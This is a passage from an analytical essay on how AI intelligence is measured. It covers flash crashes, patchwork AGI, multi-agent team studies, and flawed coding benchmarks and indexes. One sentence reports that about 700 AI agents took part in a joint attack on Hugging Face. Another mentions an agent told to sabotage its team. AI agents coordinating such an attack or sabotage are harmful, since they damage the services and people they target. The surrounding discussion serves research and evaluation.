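*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) instead attributes the events to regulation and to the splitting of trade between many exchanges. One type of order lets a trader use up the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 such events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 happened to American Airlines shares on a single day, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Most events occurred just after the main trading session opened or closed, when few orders were waiting and one large order could move the price a long way, whoever placed it. An earlier study found that single large orders set off 60 per cent of the events in 2007 and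 2008.

The explanation based on thin markets has better support. Johnson and colleagues had prices but no record of who was trading, and they admit that choosing between explanations might require such records. The match with a grandmaster's reaction time could be a coincidence. But nobody can step in during an event that lasts 25 milliseconds, whatever its cause, so people can control it only through rules set beforehand. Those rules are also hard to write by studying one program at a time. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of research on mixed groups, says that nobody can deduce the behaviour of the whole from that of the people or the machines alone.

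### How specialised systems could combine

The trading programs mostly competed with one another. Several theories describe what might happen if narrow systems cooperated instead.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a human mind consists of many small agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another picks it up and another puts it in place. For this to work, the right agents have to activate one another at the right time.

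In 2019, Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to whole AI systems and called it comprehensive AI services. In his model, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. Together, the services have to cover enough tasks, and something has to coordinate them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites Drexler as a forerunner of its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. The paper defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggests that it may first appear as a network of agents that each fall short of that definition. In its example of producing a financial report, one agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first then combines the results into a report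 that none of them could have produced alone.

Patchwork AGI requires agents with complementary skills, which may come from different training or access to different tools. The agents need a common way to exchange messages, and the AI industry has begun to agree on standards for this. They also have to be able to find one another, either through a coordinating agent or through a market where they buy each other's services. Connecting them must be cheap, or businesses won't do it. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand for such networks because a powerful general model costs too much for most jobs.

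The work also needs checking, because errors accumulate. If each of the four agents does its part correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole report is correct with a probability of

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Checks that catch and fix half of each agent's errors would raise this to 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

The financial report is a rather weak example, since a single model with a search tool and the ability to run code can now do all four jobs. A network is more useful when its members have different weaknesses. But AI systems' abilities mostly rise together, so weaker models may have little to add. Tools can fill some gaps more easily than other models can. For example, a database could supply the lasting memory that was missing from GPT-5's ability profile.

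People could fill other gaps in a network's abilities. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the goals itself but hired people for specialised or physical tasks. They also warn that such a network might become generally capable without anyone noticing, because the change may not happen at a clear moment. They would watch for networks that routinely solve many kinds of problem that no member can solve alone.

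### Do groups of AI agents beat their best member?

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four different language models in a team, let them discuss each question for four rounds and took a majority vote. They gave the models no roles. These are the results on 100 questions from each of five tests, in per cent:

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
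|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU Pro) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The teams scored below their best member on every test, though with only 100 questions a gap of one or two points means little. Discussion clearly seemed to hurt performance only in mathematics.

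Pappu and colleagues report shortfalls of 6 to 41 per cent, but these compare the team with an imaginary one that always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. That standard is very high because some right answers are lucky guesses. If four models guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one is right. Even so, the gap between 29 and 47.5 per cent on the hardest questions suggests that the models have different knowledge, as a patchwork requires.

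When teams were told which member was the expert on each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers identified the experts by checking which model did best on each question, which nobody could do in ordinary use. A patchwork would need another way to identify the expert.

A team of models may do worse than its most expert member, even when it knows which member that is. In one experiment, teams of older, cheaper models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent had NASA's reasoning about every item. The teams' errors were 79 per cent larger than that agent's when it worked alone, and telling them which agent was the expert didn't help. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in suits that control their own temperature.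 Another agent acknowledged these points, then proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

Larger teams did worse relative to the expert. Human teams in earlier studies generally matched their expert once they knew who it was. Pappu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained the models to be too agreeable, but they did not test this. The habit of compromise also meant that a member told to sabotage the team did little harm.

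*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams of language models tend to do better than a single agent on jobs they can split into separate parts, and can do worse when each step depends on the last. One team designed new nanobodies, a small kind of antibody. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models gain less from working with others. If that continues, patchwork AGI may become less likely as single models improve, because businesses will have less reason to build it.

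### If intelligence is social to begin with

People usually compare one machine with one person. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger, both at the University of Western Australia, call this a category error in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is social and depends on having a body. No scientist works alone, and even a solitary thinker uses a language that other people developed over thousands of years. They add that groups can outperform their most capable members, whereas AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate or negotiate meaning.

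In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, democracies and, more recently, corporations, because these can do things that no individual can. Bostrom did not count companies as superintelligences, but this disagreement is largely about what the word means. Weyl argues that engineers who build AI as a being separate from people make it less useful and more dangerous, because it gets no feedback from the people it affects.

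The claim that AI systems do not cooperate is no longer true, and may never have been. The agents in Pappu's experiments exchanged reasons, made concessions and reached agreements, and if anything they were too willing to compromise. According to the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a joint attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger have a stronger case when they say that machines are not accountable to one another and don't form social bonds, but a group can be effective or dangerous without accountability or social bonds.

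They are right that a single person is a poor standard for claims about society. A model that writes a better legal brief than most lawyers has not matched the legal system, which also includes judges, appeals and a public that accepts the verdict. Comparing AI with a society is harder, but we can still compare a hospital that uses AI with one that doesn't, or a team of agents with a team of engineers. Human groups need the right conditions too. According to Pappu and colleagues, groups that don't know who their expert is usually do better than their average member but not their best.

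### A country of geniuses and its supplies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the AI he expects as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, replies that such forecasts assume intelligence is all you need.

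Mukunda's main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs at a cost of almost two billion dollars. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of that, while 80 per cent went on plants in Tennessee and Washington that made uranium and plutonium. The example shows that geniuses need factories, but cost is a poor measure of importance. Without the physicists, nobody would have known how to turn the uranium and plutonium into a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress that the project had needed its scientists but could not have succeeded with them alone.

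His argument about experiments is stronger. The Wright brothers beat a rival who had 50,000 dollars of government money and an engine four times as powerful, partly because they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. AI has improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where a wrong answer shows up quickly. A cancer treatment may take years to show whether it works. Mukunda cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which says how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

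overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two for research and eight for trials. If AI makes the research a thousand times faster, p is 0.2 and s is 1,000, but the drug still takes about eight years, so the overall speed-up is only about 1.25.

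Greater intelligence could also raise the share of research that succeeds. If one drug in ten passes its trials and better choices raise this to five in ten, the same number of trials produces five times as many useful drugs, even though each still takes eight years. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate. Amodei wrote in the same 2024 essay that one should ask which other inputs become scarce once intelligence is plentiful, and gave the example of particle physicists who have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them. They disagree mainly about how severe the limits are. Amdahl's law supports Mukunda's view of how soon the first results will arrive, but it doesn't determine how many will follow.

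Mukunda also says that an advantage in thinking is not an army, a power grid or a supply chain, and can't build one overnight. This is a good reason to doubt that a datacenter could quickly create its own society, but machines can gain influence quickly in the existing one wherever institutions connect them to its systems. The fund's program in 2010 could disrupt a stock exchange without having to build one, because people had already connected it to the market and set it to sell four billion dollars' worth of contracts.

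### Who gains when access is unequal?

If the "superbeings" are people or organisations equipped with AI rather than the machines themselves, their advantage depends on what others have. Trading speed is an extreme case, because it benefits only whoever is fastest. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable meant to save traders five milliseconds. If every firm used it, they would all have paid for it without gaining an advantage over each other.

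Kirilenko and colleagues find that the benefits go disproportionately to the firms that own the technology. When these firms see that a price is about to move, they trade first, and slower traders, including other professionals, get a worse price.

Other abilities can benefit one person without leaving anyone else worse off, as when a cheap model helps a patient understand a diagnosis. Cheaper computing will help spread these benefits, and Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a given AI workload to fall steeply within a few years. Lower costs will do much less for people in a contest. A tenant whose landlord has the best legal software gains little if she can afford the same program in eight years, because the landlord may have a better one by then.

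The bottlenecks Mukunda describes also favour those who already have money. He estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan about 760 billion dollars of capital spending this year. Few governments, let alone individuals, could match that, so most people who want Amodei's geniuses will have to rent them. If factories and laboratories limit what AI can achieve, their owners can also charge more for access.

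How an organisation uses its advantage also matters. Weyl praises postwar Japanese factories for giving assembly workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. A company could use AI in the same way, or it could keep the information in head office and send its workers only instructions.

Rules can reduce the value of an advantage without taking away the technology behind it. Kirilenko and colleagues oppose a tax on high-frequency trading because the firms would pass the cost on, and the least technically skilled investors would bear most of it. They prefer to pause trading briefly when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, then restart the market with an auction. A pause of a few seconds is long enough to cancel a five-millisecond lead but makes no difference to someone saving for a pension.

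## Does scoring AI on one scale distort how it is built and judged?

A single score misleads people about an AI system when they see only the total, because the total depends on the choice of tests and hides the system's weaknesses. It is less clear that a single score also distorts how developers build AI. They do concentrate on abilities that are easy to score, but the effort needed to check answers explains this at least as well as any theory of intelligence does. The claim that scoring machines this way changes how people value one another, which worried Vallor and Smith most, has the least evidence.

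### Training on answers that a computer can check

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever brought a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can assign the rewards. If the answer to a problem is 42 and two of a model's eight attempts end in 42, a checking program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each reward, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. The training program then adjusts the model to make the steps in the successes more likely and the steps in the failures less likely. Nobody has to know which steps helped, because over many thousands of problems, helpful steps turn up in successful attempts more often than useless ones do.

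Training with automatic grading can't easily teach a model to write a good letter of condolence, because no simple program can tell whether the letter is any good. A person could grade the letters, but that would cost far more. If training takes a million graded attempts and an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent, the grading costs $1,000. If an expert earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each letter instead, it costs $10 million.

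A developer might also neglect such letters because they don't seem to require intelligence. If this narrow conception of intelligence is the reason, developers will go on ignoring an ability after it becomes cheap to grade, whereas if the reason is the cost of grading, they will start working on it. Recent changes in testing favour the cost explanation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, now has other language models judge the analysis and presentation in long business reports. It also runs a test in which a language model grades replies to 5,000 conversations about health. Language models could supply rewards in training in the same way, though they may reward a letter that merely resembles a good one.

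The cost of checking answers is only part of why AI training favors some abilities over others. Programming gets attention partly because companies pay for it, and some questions have no agreed answer to check against. Two experienced doctors may disagree about whether to tell a frightened patient everything at once, and consulting more doctors won't produce a correct answer. The ability to make such judgments will tend to lag in training whatever developers believe about intelligence. Early AI researchers chose logic and chess for a similar reason, since a proof or a checkmate settles the matter. A field can therefore act as if it held the narrow conception of intelligence even when few people in it do.

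### Two coding benchmarks that lost their meaning

Checks that are easy to run can also be bad checks. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, consists of real faults that programmers reported and fixed in twelve open-source projects. A model is given the report and the faulty code and writes a repair. Hidden tests then check whether the repair fixed the fault and whether it broke anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

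OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three faults, only one of which was in the description.

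The audit found flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems it examined, which is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The news site The Decoder wrongly applied the 59.4 per cent figure to the whole benchmark. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, so flawed tests could account for most of the 19 per cent they had left to solve.

Other flaws made models look better than they were. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, which added about six percentage points to its score. It had probably seen some of the answers. In one case, its written reasoning included a setting that the description left out and the later software version that introduced it. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce fixes from memory. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one problem and its solution when given little more than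 the problem's reference number.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and an audit suggested that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

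If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones can score at most 70 per cent, so a score of 80.3 requires passing at least a third of the broken ones too. Lax tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, may explain most of this, since the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks. Copying may explain some of the rest. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

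A company may have a self-interested reason to call a benchmark contaminated, because contamination can make its rivals look better, especially open-source ones, as The Decoder points out. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model and then retracted its own advice, which a company interested only in marketing would be unlikely to do.

Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops working once it becomes a target, fits only loosely here. Developers trained on public code because it is useful, and the answers were in it, so scores could have become inflated even if nobody had aimed at them. A single scale of intelligence isn't at fault either. SWE-bench measures one skill, and an ability profile with a separate line for programming would have contained the same errors. OpenAI warns that flawed tests can distort research priorities, but it doesn't identify a project that anyone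 started or abandoned because of these two.

### The dispute over AGI as a goal

AGI has been a goal of the field for decades, but unlike a benchmark, it has no scoring rule that everybody accepts. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that definitions of AGI differ because people value different things. Like Crane, they think that calling something intelligent is partly a way of praising it. Anyone who defines AGI must therefore decide which behaviour is worth having.

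The choice of definition can affect what laboratories build. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can enter an average American home and make coffee. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether one can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A laboratory working toward the first test would build robots, while one working toward the second would build a system more suited to selling. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such definitions depend on values, but they object when companies present the choice as a technical matter and make it without the people it affects.

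Blili-Hamelin and a larger group went further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They describe six obstacles to choosing good research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. They prefer many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

The case for a shared goal is that it lets researchers compare results and build on one another's work. The Google DeepMind researchers who proposed six levels of performance wanted a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. In 2012 Sam Adams and colleagues also wanted a common framework, but conceded that human intelligence varies too much for a detailed measure. A definition used in this modest way can be useful without measuring a single real quantity, just as a cost-of-living index can.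 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that even these definitions include value choices. For example, the DeepMind researchers left physical tasks out of their six levels without giving a reason, although checking whether a machine has made coffee is no harder than checking many kinds of mental work.

Aiming at generality has also paid off at least once, when language models overtook specialised programs. A field that pursued only separate goals might have taken longer to find out that they could. (It might also have found it out while working on translation. Nobody can rerun the history.)

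"Supporting and benefiting human beings" is a better purpose than AGI, but it is a worse target because no one could say when the field had reached it. The developers of a program that schedules operations and those of a program that designs pesticides could both claim to serve it. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to abandon AGI, but they propose measuring how fast a system learns.

Both sides may overestimate how much the term "AGI" steers research. If a machine can qualify as AGI by making coffee or by making money, the term gives little guidance to an engineer who has to improve a model by next month. She needs a specific test, and the choice of test depends largely on what is easy to check and what customers will pay for. The term probably matters more to investors, and to lawyers when a contract depends on it, as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI does.

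### How an index changes when its tests change

Buyers and journalists often need one number, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is among the best known. It is a weighted average of test scores. Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the overlap between benchmarks to put models from different years on one scale, it gives every model the same current set of tests and starts again when the set changes. These are three of its versions from 2026, with each category's weight in per cent:

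| Version | Agents | Coding | Science | General | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50, GPT-5.2 |
| 4.1.1 (August) | 34 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 63, Claude Opus 5 |
| 4.3 (September) | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 53, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 in August and 51 on the September version, though only the tests had changed. Anyone who read the last column as a history of AI would wrongly conclude that the best models got worse in September. The Decoder noted a similar drop when version 4.0 replaced version 3, with the leading scores falling from 73 to 50.

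Artificial Analysis replaces tests for good reasons. In announcing version 4.2, the company said it had dropped GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had little room left to improve on it. The same update raised the weight of tests with questions or answers that developers can't see from 20 to 40 per cent, to make cheating harder. By October, when version 5.0 appeared, the company had dropped or revised all ten of the tests in January's version but kept the index's name.

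A new test can change the distance between two models as well as their scores. On version 4.2, GPT-6 Astra was four points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, which replaced two tests, it was six points ahead. One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, sets long jobs for a model to carry out by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 59.1 per cent on it and Sol 39.9. The test has a weight of 10 per cent, so it contributes

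0.10 × (59.1 − 39.9) = 1.9

of the six points. A company that doesn't need such jobs done should ignore that part of Astra's lead.

The weights aren't the only choice behind the total. For its test of long business projects, Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs and calculates a rating like the ones that chess players have. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1, which has a weight of 15 per cent. A lead of 85 rating points, roughly Astra's lead over Sol on an earlier version of the test, is therefore worth

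15 × 85/2,000 = 0.64

points on the index. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same lead would have been worth 1.3.

Even a single test can give two very different results. AutomationBench has models carry out office tasks across several business programs without breaking set limits. Astra scores 68.5 per cent with partial credit for unfinished tasks, but it finished only 41.6 per cent of all tasks without breaking a limit. Grok 4.6 is close behind on the first measure, at 66.7 per cent. The nearest rival that Artificial Analysis names on the second is Claude Fable 5.1, at 32.1 per cent. The second measure is more useful to an employer who has to redo any unfinished task.

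Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 points on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' index, but Fable was better at long business projects and scientific programming, and Astra at typed commands and office tasks. Each index task cost $7.63 on average with Fable and $3.26 with Astra, so a buyer who saw only the tie could pay more than twice as much as necessary. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the cost difference in its opening lines.

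The company publishes every weight and component, and says that the index is mostly in English, leaves out speech and may not suit every use. It also claims that no other measure is a more useful summary of language models. That may well be true, and someone choosing among hundreds of models needs a starting point. Raschka's online gallery of language models shows one way to use the index better. Its entries give a four-part profile beside the total, so a reader can see whether a model's strength is in coding or in science.

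The index has also moved away from the narrow conception of intelligence. Version 4.0 dropped three tests, which covered academic knowledge, competition mathematics and short programming puzzles. AI companies had long cited these tests in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis replaced them with the kind of work people are paid to do, and gave such work more weight in June. One part of the score now rewards a model for not inventing answers. But Vallor's complaint about OpenAI's definition of AGI now applies more strongly to the index, because paid work accounts for more of the score.

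### Does a language model have an IQ?

People sometimes describe a language model as having an IQ of, for example, 130. An IQ score gives a person's position in a human population. Psychologists give a test to a large sample, set the average at 100, and count 15 points for each standard deviation above or below it, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average and higher than about 98 per cent of people. The score's usefulness depends on how abilities correlate in that population.

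The six older models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested illustrate the difficulty. They scored above 99.9 per cent of people on general information, which corresponds to an IQ of about 146. On the visual part, five of the six were below 99 per cent of people, which corresponds to 65 or less. A simple average gives about 105, a little above the ordinary person, and describes nothing that these models could do. Suppose that the two kinds of score correlate at 0.6 among people. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of

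15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) = 13.4

so a gap of 81 points is six standard deviations wide. If scores follow the usual bell curve, roughly one person in a billion would have one that large in this direction. An IQ of 105 tells an employer something useful about a job applicant partly because such applicants practically never turn up.

Another problem is that a model's training data may include published test questions and their answers. Psychologists keep their tests confidential because practice on the actual questions spoils the score.

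Giving a machine a human test can still disprove a claim that machines are unable to do a certain task, and it can show where one model has improved on another. When Google's models caught up on algebra in pictures, the improvement was real, whatever it would mean in a person. The scores may even predict how models will compare on other tests, since scores among models correlate strongly. But researchers have to establish each prediction with data from models rather than rely on a century of data on people.

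### Measuring generality in place of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues would avoid these problems by giving up on measuring intelligence. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that we want systems with a wide range of abilities, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that success reflects a hidden trait. They would keep only the first. To illustrate, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for the whole range. The second prepares it for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all the games and fails, because the games' demands conflict.

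The third engineer fails because the story is written that way. Among people, fitness and coordination help with many sports, and an engineer who improved a robot's balance might improve its play in all three games. But the first engineer succeeds without needing to know whether such a common ability exists, which is enough to support Dhar and colleagues' main point.

Their basic measure is an average that weights each task by how likely it is to come up, which is almost what Artificial Analysis already calculates. Calling the result generality rather than intelligence is a smaller claim, though the arithmetic is the same. A buyer who reads that a model is general will ask which tasks it can do, but may assume that an intelligent model can also do tasks it wasn't tested on.

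Averaging over many tasks also gives a better estimate of performance on new ones. Dhar and colleagues argue that using n tasks instead of one divides the margin of error by about √n, so sixteen tasks would cut it to a quarter. This holds only if the new tasks come from the same range as the old ones. A test made up of American office work may be a poor guide to how well an AI would perform in a Nairobi clinic.

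An average also hides the pattern of failures. One model may fail only on the hardest tasks, while another with the same average fails at random on easy ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success, ψ, against difficulty, h, and measure how widely the successes spread around their average difficulty, h̄:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

They define generality as 1/S. The plot is useful, but the formula doesn't measure what they intend. Suppose that model A solves every task up to a difficulty of 6 and none beyond. Its generality is 1/√18, or 0.24. Model B is a specialist that solves one task in ten at each difficulty up to 6. Its generality is 1/√1.8, or 0.75. The formula rates the specialist as about three times as general because it doesn't adjust for each model's total success. Dividing S² by total success would give both models 0.58, so it wouldn't distinguish them either. A plot of success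 against difficulty for each kind of task would easily distinguish them, but it wouldn't provide a single number.

Dhar and colleagues also slightly overstate how badly intelligence tests predict practical performance. They show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI than on several practical tasks, such as picking names out of a text. But scores on most benchmarks correlate, so a high rank on one still helps somewhat in choosing between two models.

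### Separate thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers already avoid relying on a single scale when mistakes could do the most harm. Their safety frameworks set separate thresholds for dangers such as hacking, helping someone make biological weapons and automating AI research. When a model crosses a threshold, it needs stronger protection before they develop or release it further. A model could cross the threshold for hacking but be far below the one for biology. Its developer would then have to strengthen protections against hacking, even if the model ranked tenth on a general index.

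This is good evidence that AI companies don't judge models by a single score alone. When the stakes are high, they use something close to an ability profile because, as Bengio argues, a machine can be dangerous without being superior overall. They may rank models by intelligence in their advertising, but their decisions about the worst risks are supposed to depend on what a model can do in a particular field.

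Separate thresholds still need sound tests. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it connected the benchmark with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It said that preparing for dangerous abilities must include examining the tests, to avoid underestimating or overestimating a model. By the time OpenAI later confirmed that tracking progress in programming was part of the framework, the benchmark had failed.

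A test that rejects correct repairs makes a model look weaker than it is, so a developer's safety team may judge it safe when it isn't. A memorised answer makes a model look stronger than it is, which mainly hurts customers who rely on the model. A benchmark can have both faults, as SWE-bench Verified did, and they don't reliably cancel out.

Thresholds for dangerous abilities also don't help with ordinary decisions. A school that wants a program to comment on essays doesn't need to know whether the program could design a virus. It has to rely on public scores, the seller's claims or its own trial, and it would learn how the comments affect its pupils only from the trial.

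### Do people come to value different abilities?

*How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* adds to the argument that AI narrows our idea of ourselves. It observes that AI companies advertise their models' results on admission tests for law and graduate schools while those tests are being abandoned as unfair and inadequate measures of human ability. A machine's high score may restore some of the tests' prestige. The essay predicts that such comparisons will eventually affect whom people regard as intelligent, and therefore who holds power.

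The evidence for this is thin. The essay argues from historical examples and does not measure opinions. Neither Smith nor Vallor compared how people judged one another before and after encountering capable machines.

Smith feared that people would expect more reckoning of one another, but Daston's history of calculation suggests the opposite. If language models have the same effect as calculating machines did, fluent writing and quick recall will lose prestige, and the abilities that Vallor wants to protect may gain it.

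An experiment could at least test the immediate effect. Researchers could show several hundred managers the same two job applicants, one excellent at analysing figures and the other at dealing with distressed customers. Half the managers would first read that software now analyses figures better than any person. These managers should choose the analyst more often than the others do if Smith was right, and less often if Daston's history applies better here.

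A manager may stop hiring analysts because software does the work more cheaply, yet still think as highly of them as ever. Pay and esteem can also continue after a skill is no longer needed. People still admire Magnus Carlsen and pay to watch him play chess, though no one needs a grandmaster to find the best move any more. Researchers would therefore have to ask managers whom they respect as well as whom they would hire, and follow both answers for years.
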